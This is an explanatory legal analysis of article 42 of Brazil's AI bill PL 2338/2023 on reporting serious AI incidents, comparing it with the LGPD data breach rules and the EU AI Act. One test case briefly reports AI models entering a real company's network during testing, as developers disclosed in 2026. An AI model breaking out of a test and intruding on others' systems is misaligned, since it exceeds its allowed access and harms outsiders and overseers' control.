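# Serious incident reporting in Brazil's artificial intelligence bill (PL 2338/2023)

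## What is Brazil's AI bill, and who would receive an incident report?

Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338/2023, would oblige those who develop, distribute or deploy AI systems to notify a public authority of serious security incidents, such as those that endanger life or halt critical infrastructure. The authority would assess how serious the incident is and could order steps to limit or reverse its effects. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but in November 2026 it was still awaiting a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

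A firm usually learns of a failure well before any regulator does, so a prompt report lets the regulator step in while the harm is still small. A regulator can also see patterns across reports that no single firm can see. If a program that reads chest scans misses tumours in one hospital, the staff may attribute it to chance. A regulator with similar reports from five hospitals has reason to suspect the program. Someone has to see all the reports to notice such a pattern, but under the Brazilian bill, incidents in different sectors would mostly go to different regulators.

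### The bill's path through Congress

A commission of jurists that Brazil's Senate (Senado Federal) set up in 2022 prepared the first draft of the bill, according to a Senate rapporteur's later report. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, filed the bill in 2023. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed general national rules for developing and using AI, to protect fundamental rights and ensure that systems are safe and reliable.

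In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, which examined the bill and seven related bills. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the committee approved a rewritten version on 5 December 2024 and that the full Senate adopted it five days later, with four senators recorded as voting against it. The Senate sent its text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

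In the Chamber of Deputies, a special committee took up the bill, with deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who proposes the Chamber's own version. If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, so the Chamber's leaders have a reason to seek agreement beforehand. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that deputies were still drafting the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). The elections have passed and the Chamber has still not voted on the bill, so the Senate text is the latest version that either house has adopted. The bill that the Chamber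 passed in early December 2026 is a separate measure on digital markets.

### Who would have to report

The bill's term for those who must report is "AI agents". It means people and organisations, never autonomous software. Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, put the definitions to the committee a week before the final vote. Gomes, in *Complementação de voto*, distinguished three roles:

- A developer builds an AI system, or has one built to order, so as to market it or use it in a service of its own, under its own name or brand.
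- A distributor makes a system available for somebody else to deploy.
- A deployer uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. The role extends to configuring or maintaining the system, and to supplying data for its operation and monitoring.

Individuals, companies and public bodies can all fill these roles, and developers and distributors are included whether or not they charge for the system. One organisation may hold two roles. A bank that writes its own fraud-detection program is both developer and deployer, but if it buys the program, the vendor is the developer and the bank is only the deployer. Roles can also change. Several senators wanted the law to state that giving a system a new purpose would not by itself change an agent's role, but Gomes rejected the idea because a new purpose alone can alter the risk.

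The bill would not apply to a person's private, non-economic use of AI, to systems built and used only for national defence, to research and testing before a system reaches the market, or to services that only store and carry data for AI systems. Tests in real conditions would still have to comply.

Article 42 places the reporting duty on "the AI agent", in the singular. When the same system has a developer, a distributor and a deployer, the article does not specify whether one report is enough or each must send its own.

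Most other obligations in the bill depend on how risky a system is. Article 13 bans uses of "excessive risk", such as systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems are lawful but carry extra duties, and people affected by them may ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and have a human review it. Generative and general-purpose systems have their own rules, which are stricter for systems that pose a "systemic risk" to fundamental rights. All other systems have light obligations. In a March 2026 technical note, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from several sectors of society, summarized these as telling people that they are dealing with AI, protecting their data and not discriminating.

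Regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses, but firms would mostly classify their own systems, and article 12 makes the preliminary assessment optional. CGI.br objected that it makes no sense for a law to base duties on risk and then let firms skip assessing that risk. This weakness matters less for incident reports than for other duties, because article 42 does not mention risk categories and, read literally, also applies to deployers of systems that are not high-risk.

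### The regulators

The bill would join existing regulators in a network, the National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA), rather than create a single AI regulator. No regulator in the network would be subordinate to another.

The competent authority, which coordinates this network, is the ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator. As coordinator, it would issue general rules that bind the whole network, including the procedures for reporting serious incidents. It would also be the "residual regulator", with full power to make rules, carry out inspections and impose penalties in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own.

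Everywhere else, that power belongs to the sectoral authorities, which the bill defines as federal executive bodies that regulate particular fields of economic or government activity. Commenting on an earlier draft, ANPD (2024) gave the telecommunications agency Anatel and the central bank as examples, and recommended itself as the most suitable coordinator. That draft left the choice of coordinator to the executive, but the Senate text names the ANPD.

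The other two bodies in the SIA are the Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA) and the CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists. Regulators would harmonise their work through the CRIA, which the ANPD would chair or otherwise coordinate. Article 42 gives neither body a role in receiving incident reports. One senator proposed seats in the SIA for business confederations, but Gomes rejected this, arguing that the system exists to coordinate public bodies and not to represent interests.

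Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, gives two reasons for spreading the work across many agencies. AI now helps to monitor dams, analyse clinical tests and manage motorway traffic, and no single agency could have the expertise or the budget to regulate all of that. A "super agency" would also run a considerable risk of capture by the firms it oversees. On Palma's reading, the ANPD is a generalist that writes the common rules and deals with specific matters only by exception.

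Because of this division, article 42 of Gomes's committee text requires the AI agent to report to the sectoral authority, not to the ANPD as coordinator. The official record of the next seven days shows one more accepted amendment, on online content, and a change of wording in article 44, but neither concerns who receives the report.

Some senators tried to delete the ANPD's residual role, arguing that it created an overlap and an undue concentration of powers. Gomes kept the role but reworded the article to make clear that the ANPD acts only where a field has no sectoral authority. If the role had been deleted, incident reports in those fields would have had no obvious recipient.

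Article 45 leaves the list of SIA members to a later act of the federal executive, so the bill does not name any sectoral authority.

### The executive's companion bill

On 8 December 2025 the government introduced a second bill in the Chamber, PL 6237/2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) records. It covers much the same ground as the SIA chapter of PL 2338/2023. In Brazil only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new tasks. Because PL 2338/2023 came from a senator, a court could strike down its institutional chapter for that reason alone. Lawyers call this a defect of initiative, and CGI.br's *Nota Técnica sobre o PL 6.237/2025* gives avoiding it as the purpose of the second bill. The three ministers who signed the explanatory memorandum put it more gently,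 saying they thought it "necessary and opportune" for the executive itself to propose how it should organise.

The government's bill changes the Senate's design in PL 2338/2023, as Marques Junior (2025) notes in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a Brazilian Bar Institute document that reproduces the government's text. It places a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. This council would approve the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sectoral authorities then carry out. The CRIA would keep its initials but become the Committee on Regulation and Innovation in AI, an advisory body for civil society and business, so the regulators would no longer have a council of their own.

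| | Senate text (PL 2338/2023) | Government bill (PL 6237/2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the system | ANPD as coordinator | CBIA, a council of ministers and the ANPD |
| CRIA | Council for cooperation between regulators | Advisory committee of civil society and business |
| ANPD as residual regulator | Economic activities without a regulator | Economic and social activities without a regulator |
| Procedures for incident reports | ANPD, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA | ANPD, after non-binding consultation of the SIA |
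| Who receives incident information | Sectoral authority | Sectoral authority, or the ANPD as residual regulator |

PL 6237/2025 creates no reporting duty of its own, so it relies on PL 2338/2023 for one. The bills' wording also differs, since the Senate text refers to notifying a "serious" incident, while the government's version has the authorities receive an "auditable record" of "relevant" security incidents and of the measures taken. A record that a firm keeps and hands over later may not be equivalent to a prompt notification.

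### A bank, a hospital and a general chatbot

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection system wrongly freezes thousands of accounts, and this is serious enough to count as a reportable incident. The bank would report to the central bank, which already supervises it and which the ANPD treated as a natural member of the network. This is about the clearest case under the bill. It is less clear where the software company that built the system should report, since the central bank may have no authority over it. The central bank also might not handle a failure in the program the same bank uses to screen job applicants, because hiring is not a banking matter and a sectoral authority's power over AI extends only as far as its existing legal remit.

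A hospital's incident report could go to one of several authorities. If the scan-reading program from the earlier example is a medical device, the report would most likely go to Anvisa, the federal health surveillance agency, which regulates such devices. A program that allocates beds or schedules operations is harder to place because it may not be a medical device. Another federal agency, the ANS, regulates private health insurers, and the Ministry of Health might also qualify as a sectoral authority. State and municipal health departments license and inspect many hospitals, but they could not receive the report because the definition covers only federal bodies. The executive has yet to write its list of authorities, which could settle much of this if it also assigns uses to each authority.

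The ANPD would receive incident reports about a general chatbot that is open to the public and tied to no particular industry. This is an inference from the Senate text. Article 42 mentions only the sectoral authority, but article 47 gives the ANPD full regulatory power where no sectoral authority exists. PL 6237/2025 would remove the doubt by listing the ANPD as a recipient alongside the sectoral authorities.

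Who receives the report also depends on how the chatbot is used. If a bank offers it to customers and it gives them ruinous instructions, the bank would presumably report the incident to the central bank, and the chatbot's developer would report the same incident to the ANPD. Article 42 has no rule for passing a report from one authority to the other, a gap that proposals for a single reporting channel would close. If a charity runs the chatbot as a free advice line, even the ANPD's role is debatable, because the Senate text limits the agency's residual power to "economic activities".

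These doubts matter because, under article 42, an agent has to report only after the sectoral authority has set a deadline and criteria for seriousness. If no authority regarded a field as its own, nobody would set them, and agents in that field would never have a duty to report.

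## What must be reported, how soon, and what can the authority do next?

The reporting duty is set out entirely in Article 42 of the bill's Senate text. The article's opening sentence lists harms as examples of a "serious security incident," starting with danger to life. Two short paragraphs follow, one on when the duty begins and one on what the authority does with a report.

### How the article changed

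The reporting duty was in article 31 of the bill that Pacheco filed in 2023, which the Senado Federal published. Gomes (2024) moved it to article 38 in the June 2024 *Parecer* and rewrote much of it. It became article 42 later that year. The last column of the table follows the final text of 19 December 2024 (National Congress of Brazil, 2024).

| | 2023 bill, art. 31 | Committee version, June 2024, art. 38 | Senate text, art. 42 |
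|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Competent authority | "Relevant authorities" | Sectoral authority |
| Deadline | "Reasonable period", which the competent authority defines | "Reasonable period", which the competent authority defines | A period that the sectoral authority sets |
| Condition before the duty begins | None | Competent authority has set the deadline and criteria for seriousness | Sectoral authority has set the deadline and criteria for seriousness |
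| Life, critical infrastructure, property or environment, fundamental rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information integrity and the democratic process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and speech that promotes hatred or violence | No | Yes | No |
| Freedom of expression | No | No | Yes |
| Who checks seriousness and orders measures | Competent authority | Competent authority | Sectoral authority |

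The condition in the third row is the most important change. Under the 2023 wording, a lawyer could argue that an agent had to report within a reasonable time even if the authority had not yet defined one. The later versions rule out that argument because no report is due until the authority has acted.

According to DataGuidance's *Commission publishes report on new amendments to AI bill* (2024), the changes of 28 November 2024 included a stronger role for the sectoral authorities in incident notification. This was less than two weeks before the Senate's vote.

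Read literally, the June 2024 list of harms covered serious violations *of* the spread of disinformation and hate speech, but the drafters presumably meant the spread itself. The Senate text does not contain this phrase.

One senator tried to limit the list to physical and material harm, arguing that the references to rights, information and democracy were ambiguous, but Gomes refused. Two days later he removed information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for naming new high-risk uses. He kept them in article 42 because it concerns the reporting of serious incidents, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). An AI agent may therefore have to report harm to the democratic process even though regulators could not use that harm as a criterion for classifying the system as high-risk.

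### Who reports, and about which systems

The 2023 bill had only two categories of AI agent, suppliers and operators, which correspond roughly to developers and deployers. Distributors were added later.

Article 42 sets no risk threshold, and the omission looks deliberate. The drafters said so when they wanted to limit a duty to high-risk systems, as in article 9, on explaining to people how to exercise their rights. Article 42 is also in a separate chapter from the rules on high-risk systems.

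Regulators could still lighten the reporting duty for some agents. Article 1 requires the SIA to create simplified regimes for open standards and formats that are not high-risk, for research and innovation in industry, and for certain projects of public interest. These regimes may make the law's obligations more flexible, but it is unclear whether they could waive incident reports entirely.

### The list of harms

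Article 42 names five groups of harm:

- Risk to people's lives and physical integrity. A risk is enough here, so a near miss can count. If the hospital's scan-reading program misses a tumour and a doctor notices in time, the hospital may still have something to report.
- Interruption of critical infrastructure operations. The interruption must actually happen. The bill has no definition of critical infrastructure, although the 2023 version's list of high-risk uses gives traffic control and the supply of water and electricity as examples.
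- Serious damage to property or the environment.
- Serious violations of fundamental rights.
- Serious violations of information integrity, freedom of expression or the democratic process. Article 4 defines information integrity as the result of an "information ecosystem" that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information in good time. It is hard to see how a firm would judge whether one failure of one system had seriously violated that.

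The article introduces the list with "including when", so its items are examples, and other kinds of serious incident could also be reportable.

The word "security" could narrow the duty much more than the list does. Article 4 contains thirty definitions but none of "security incident", and the Portuguese word *segurança* means both security and safety. A narrow reading would cover only attacks, leaks and technical breakdowns, while a broad one would also cover a system that harms people while working exactly as designed.

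The narrow reading has some support. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, uses "security incident" for data breaches, so Brazilian lawyers already associate the phrase with compromised data. "Incident" also suggests a single event more than a lasting flaw in a program.

The broad reading fits the rest of the bill better. The list includes violations of rights and harm to democracy, which often happen without any breach, as when a hiring program discriminates against women. The chapter's title uses "serious incident" without the word "security", and article 46 requires the ANPD to write procedures for reporting serious incidents, "particularly when they affect fundamental rights". Where the drafters meant the protection of computers and data, as in article 2, they wrote "information security" and "cybersecurity". Article 43 also keeps existing cybersecurity law in force alongside the bill,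 which would be odd if article 42 were itself mainly a cybersecurity rule.

The sectoral authorities would still write the criteria for what makes an incident serious, so one authority could adopt the narrow reading and another the broad one.

### Three test cases

No authority has applied the article to real events, so what follows is inference from its wording.

Suppose a government program that screens benefit claims wrongly refuses thousands of people. Brazil's constitution lists social security and assistance to people in need as social rights, so refusals on this scale look like a serious violation of fundamental rights. But nobody has attacked the program, and it may be applying its rules as written, so the case is reportable only on the broad reading of "security". The criteria would also have to specify how many wrong refusals count as an incident, since a single one is only a complaint.

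The benefits agency would have to report as the deployer, but it might have no authority to report to. Paying social benefits is hardly an economic activity, so the ANPD's residual role may not cover it. If the executive names no sectoral authority for social security either, the duty to report never begins. This would be strange for a use that the 2023 bill expressly listed as high-risk. The ANPD could still use article 49, which lets it request details of an AI system from a public body at any time and issue a technical opinion.

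The second case, reported in the press in January 2026, is the sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Such images violate the rights to privacy, honour and one's own image when they show real people who did not consent to them. As with the benefits program, the system did what its users asked, so only the broad reading would make this case reportable. Most users would be exempt as private individuals, so xAI, as the system's developer, would have the duty to report, probably to the ANPD.

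A general chatbot may fall outside article 13's ban on systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, because it has many other purposes. The reporting duty applies regardless of a system's purpose, and it would not be affected by the senators' decision to take AI used in internet applications off the high-risk list. A company might object under article 77, which came from an amendment to leave rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation. That objection seems weaker for a company whose own system makes the images than for one that only hosts them.

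In the third case, an AI model enters a real company's network during a test, as several developers disclosed in 2026. This is a security incident in the ordinary sense, so the question is whether the exemption for testing before release applies. The 2023 bill did not include this exemption, which DataGuidance lists among the changes of 28 November 2024. The exemption does not apply if the model is already on the market.

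If the model is unreleased, whether the testing exemption applies depends on what counts as a test in "real conditions". The exemption does not cover such tests, and the bill does not define the term. A developer could argue that it set up a closed simulation and that the connection to the outside world was a mistake. A regulator could reply that a test that reaches somebody else's network takes place in real conditions, whatever the developer intended. The regulator has the better argument, since an exemption for testing makes little sense where outsiders can get hurt.

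A brief intrusion that damages nothing does not fit any of the listed harms well, so the developer would have to report it only if it met the authority's criteria for a serious incident. The bill sets rules for AI in Brazil, so it probably would not cover a test that a foreign developer runs abroad against a foreign company. The company whose network the model entered would have no duty under article 42 unless it was also an agent for that system.

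### The deadline and the contents of a report

No version of the article gives a deadline in hours or days. The Senate text drops even the word "reasonable" and leaves the deadline entirely to the sectoral authorities, so a bank and a hospital could have different deadlines for similar failures. Article 42 sets no date by which the authorities must decide. The ANPD's general rules on procedure could create a common reporting form but do not guarantee a common deadline.

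The article also leaves open when the reporting period begins. It could begin when the incident occurs, when the agent learns of it, or when the agent concludes that it is serious. The first option would work badly for AI because a flawed system can do harm for months before anybody notices. If a hospital discovered that its program had been missing tumours since the spring, its report would already be late. The third option would let a firm delay its report by prolonging its own inquiry. Counting from when the agent learns of the incident avoids both problems, though regulators would still have to decide how much the agent must know before the period begins.

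The 2023 bill set a separate duty in its rules on impact assessments. An agent that learned of an unexpected risk to people's rights, after putting a system on the market or into service, had to tell the authority and the people affected "immediately". A compliance guide from the vendor Moklabs (2026) lists much the same duty for the later text, so it seems to have survived. It could easily overlap with the duty to report serious incidents, since a newly discovered bias in a credit-scoring program might be an unexpected risk, a serious incident or both.

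Article 42 itself does not oblige anyone to inform the people affected. It also doesn't list what a report must contain, though the ANPD's procedures presumably would. To judge how serious an incident is and decide on measures, an authority would need to know at least which system failed, what happened and when, how many people it affected and what the agent has done since. A deployer will often lack some of this information. For example, a bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model cannot inspect that model. Article 32 would help because it requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems that others build on to cooperate with other agents in reducing risks, to the extent of their own participation.

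The public might not see the reports. Article 44 creates a public database of high-risk AI, but its stated contents are the public documents from impact assessments, not incident reports.

### What the authority can do next

Once a report arrives, the sectoral authority verifies how serious the incident is, so the agent's own assessment is provisional. If necessary, the authority may then order the agent to take steps to reverse or mitigate the effects. Article 42 does not list these steps, so they would depend on the case. For example, the central bank might tell a bank to unfreeze the accounts that its fraud-detection system blocked and to have staff review new alerts until the bank has corrected the fault.

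The sectoral authority would investigate what went wrong mainly through the supervisory powers it already has in its field. It may also request the preliminary assessment in which a firm classified its system's risk, if the firm made one. Article 49 gives the ANPD further powers to carry out or order an audit and, where it suspects a breach, to investigate jointly with the sectoral authorities.

These powers cover fewer systems than the reporting duty does. Audits cover only high-risk systems and those with "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms, and joint investigations cover only high-risk systems. The ANPD might therefore receive a report of an incident with an ordinary chatbot but have no power under article 49 to audit the system. However, article 12 allows the ANPD, after hearing the agent's defence, to reclassify a system and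 to require an impact assessment. After a serious incident, the ANPD could therefore move a system into the high-risk category, where the audit powers apply.

Article 50 lets the authority take preventive measures, including a fine to force compliance, before or during a formal penalty procedure if there is evidence or a well-founded fear that the agent may cause irreparable or hard-to-repair harm. However, the December committee text by Gomes gives this power to the ANPD, as competent authority, and not to the sectoral authority that receives the report. A sectoral authority that cannot act under its own sector's law would have to bring in the ANPD quickly.

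Sectoral authorities may also settle a case by agreeing with the agent on commitments to correct an irregularity or resolve a dispute.

### Penalties for failing to report

The bill has no special penalty for staying silent. A failure to report would be an infringement like any other, and article 50 sets out the possible sanctions:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the infringement;
- exclusion for up to five years from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules;
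- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, either temporary or permanent;
- a ban on processing certain databases.

The maximum fine is R$50 million per infringement. For private companies, the article also refers to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes, but how the two limits interact is unclear. The 2023 wording suggests a fine of up to 2% that can never exceed R$50 million. The December committee text has a stray "or" before the percentage, which could make it an alternative ceiling. Since 2% of R$2.5 billion is R$50 million, the difference matters only to groups with revenue above R$2.5 billion. A group with revenue of R$10 billion would risk a fine of up to R$50 million on the first reading and R$200 million on the second. The first reading is more likely because the article still limits the fine "in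 total" to R$50 million.

An authority could punish a failure to report only if it learned of the incident some other way, such as from customer complaints or the press. Article 46 also requires the ANPD to receive anonymous complaints and protect the identity of whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a firm has hidden an incident could report it through that channel.

Before imposing a penalty, the authority must give the agent a full chance to defend itself and weigh factors such as the degree of harm and any benefit to the agent. Factors in the agent's favour include cooperation, prompt correction and internal procedures that it can show it has used repeatedly to reduce risk. Under article 40, joining a voluntary code of good practice or adopting governance measures may also count as a sign of good faith. The governance programme in the article includes plans for reversing harmful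 results, which an agent would need if an authority ordered it to undo an incident's effects.

The list of factors does not include reporting on time, although an authority would probably treat it as cooperation. Article 42 offers no immunity in return for a report, so an agent that reports promptly may be giving the authority the first evidence in a case against itself.

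## How does the duty compare with data breach notification and the EU AI Act?

Article 42 uses the same term, "security incident", and the same follow-up procedure as the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. Most of the harms Article 42 lists also appear in the European Union's AI Act. Both laws specify details that the bill leaves to regulators, such as when the reporting period begins.

### Data breaches under the LGPD

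Article 48 of the LGPD requires the controller, the person or organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, to report any security incident that may cause "relevant risk or damage" to the people whose data it holds. ANPD's *Resolução nº 15, de 24 de abril de 2024* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and defines a security incident as a confirmed adverse event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity of personal data. The duty therefore does not cover suspected incidents or AI failures that do not affect personal data.

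An incident is reportable if it meets two conditions. It must be capable of significantly affecting people's interests and fundamental rights, for example by exposing them to fraud, discrimination or physical harm, or by cutting them off from a service. It must also involve at least one of these:

- sensitive data, which includes health records;
- data about children, adolescents or elderly people;
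- financial data;
- passwords and other login data;
- data under legal, judicial or professional secrecy;
- data on a large scale.

The controller has three business days to notify the ANPD, counting from when it learns that the incident affected personal data. Small organisations have six. The notice must describe the data, the number of people affected, the likely consequences, the cause if known, the security measures before and after the incident, and the reasons for any delay in reporting. The controller can add information for another 20 business days if it gives reasons, so it can report on time before it knows everything.

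Within the same three days, the controller must also tell the people affected, in simple language and individually where it can identify them. Otherwise, it must post a notice prominently, for example on its website or social media, for at least three months.

Controllers must keep a record of every incident for at least five years, including those they decided not to report and why. The ANPD can therefore check later whether a firm had good grounds for not reporting. Article 42 of the AI bill does not require such a record.

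The ANPD may inspect or audit the controller at any time. It may order urgent preventive measures without hearing the controller first, and set a daily fine to enforce them. After assessing how serious the incident is, it may order the controller to publicise it in the media or to take steps to reverse or mitigate its effects. The resolution treats these orders as preventive measures, not penalties. If the ANPD discovers an incident that a controller failed to report, it can demand the missing notices and open penalty proceedings. Under article 52 of the LGPD, the maximum fine for a company is 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement.

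The AI bill follows the same sequence of assessment and orders as the data breach rules, and even repeats the words "reverse or mitigate". Since the bill's list of harms goes far beyond data, the drafters probably meant to borrow only the procedure, not the definition.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's term is "serious incident", without the word "security". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition in article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

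- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A benefits program that unlawfully refuses thousands of claims could fit this definition even if nobody has attacked it. It is harder to decide how remote a consequence can be and still qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), an academic paper, questions how authorities could assess this uniformly.

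Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the bill's developer, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These are the national bodies that police product rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition that includes the changes of July 2026, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

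- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if somebody has died, with a duty to report as soon as the provider or deployer suspects that the system was the cause;
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states.

A provider that is still looking for the cause cannot wait indefinitely to report, but it may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

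After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately report every serious incident to the European Commission. This lets the Commission see incidents across countries and sectors, an overview that article 42 of the Brazilian bill does not give any single body.

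Deployers have a smaller role than providers. Under article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the deployer takes over when the provider has not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

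The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, almost two months late, and asked for examples of overlap with other reporting duties, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

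### What the 2026 changes postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define them, so providers will probably not have to report until those rules apply. Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

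Under the same regulation, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will receive reports on two groups of systems. The first is high-risk systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, with exceptions for medical devices and some other uses. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the provider's home country.

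### General-purpose models

A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Under article 55, their providers must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, ahead of the duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not cover the duty for general-purpose models.

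The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that providers may use to show compliance. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident, in article 3(49), does not mention cyberattacks, so an intrusion that causes none of the four results listed there may fall outside it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

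The Commission also has a reporting template for these models. The template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Brazil's article 42 contains no such assurance. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Brazil's bill has no separate incident rules for such models. The same article would apply to a company with a billion users and to a clinic that uses one diagnostic program.

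### The three duties side by side

The table leaves out the EU's separate duty for general-purpose models.

| | LGPD and Resolution 15 | EU AI Act, art. 73 | Brazil's bill, art. 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Controller of the data | Provider of a high-risk system, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Any AI agent |
| Trigger | Confirmed data security incident that may cause relevant risk or damage | Incident or malfunction that leads to one of four harms | "Serious security incident", with a list of examples |
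| Deadline | 3 business days | 15, 10 or 2 days | Sectoral authority sets it |
| Start of the period | Controller learns that the incident affected personal data | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Not specified |
| Recipient | ANPD | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | Sectoral authority |
| Notice to those affected | Yes, within 3 business days | No | No |
| Follow-up by the reporter | Additions within 20 business days; five-year record | Investigation, risk assessment and corrective action | Whatever the authority orders |
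| Follow-up by the authority | May audit, order publicity or order mitigation | Must take appropriate measures within 7 days | Verifies seriousness; may order mitigation |
| Maximum fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement | Depends on national law; for systems under the AI Office, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million per infringement, on the likelier reading |

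Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties it lists, but the duty to report serious incidents (article 73) is not among them. National law therefore largely determines the fine for failing to report to a national authority. The 2026 regulation closed this gap for systems under the AI Office, which may fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed".

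Brazil's bill is broader than the AI Act in several ways. It covers systems that are not high-risk, and it places the duty on deployers and distributors as well as developers. A risk to life is enough to trigger the duty, whereas the European definition requires actual death or serious harm. The bill also lists any interruption of critical infrastructure, so a program that shuts down a city's water supply for an afternoon could be reportable in Brazil. In the EU, the same failure would probably not count as a disruption of infrastructure because it is reversible. The AI Act also has no separate category for information integrity or the democratic process.

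The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while the bill's covers only "serious violations" of those rights. If a hiring program unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her sex, the European definition seems to include the case, but a Brazilian authority could reasonably treat it as an individual complaint rather than a serious incident.

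The bill is vaguer than the LGPD and the EU AI Act about what an agent must know before it reports. The LGPD requires a confirmed event, and the AI Act accepts a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm. Article 42 of the bill has no test of causation. This could be a serious problem in hospitals, where patients often die of several causes and doctors may disagree about whether a program's error contributed to a death.

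### Example: a tampered triage system

Suppose that in June 2029 an intruder breaks into a private hospital's triage program, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. All the postponed European rules should apply by then, and the example assumes that Brazil will have enacted article 42 as the Senate passed it.

On Monday 4 June, the intruder copies patient records and alters the program so that it gives some urgent cases a low priority. A man with chest pain waits for hours and dies that evening. On Tuesday 5 June, the hospital's technicians discover that somebody has copied the records. On Monday 11 June, a review of the death shows that the program gave the man the wrong score. The hospital informs the software's developer the same day.

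The leak clearly meets the LGPD test because health records are sensitive data and their exposure can seriously harm patients. The hospital learns of the leak on 5 June, so it must notify both the ANPD and the patients within three business days, by Friday 8 June.

The altered scores may also be a data incident. A priority score is information about a patient's health, and the ANPD's definition of integrity covers unauthorised changes to personal data. So the hospital might have had an incident to report to the ANPD even if the intruder had copied no data. Because it discovers the altered scores after sending its first notice, it could add them within the next 20 business days.

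Under the AI bill, this is a serious security incident on either reading of "security", because somebody attacked the system and a patient died. But the bill sets no deadline for reporting it. If the sectoral authority chose three business days from when the agent learns of the incident, the report would be due on Thursday 14 June. If it counted from the attack instead, the report would be due on 7 June, four days before the hospital knew that the program had failed. If the authority had set no deadline, the hospital would not yet have to report the AI incident, because under article 42 the duty begins only once the authority has set a deadline and criteria for seriousness.

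Suppose the same thing happens in an EU country, with a system that first reached the market after the high-risk rules began to apply. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so this one is high-risk. The hospital must inform the provider immediately, and the provider must report the death as soon as it suspects that the program caused it. The final deadline is Thursday 21 June, ten days after the hospital and the provider learned of the faulty score.

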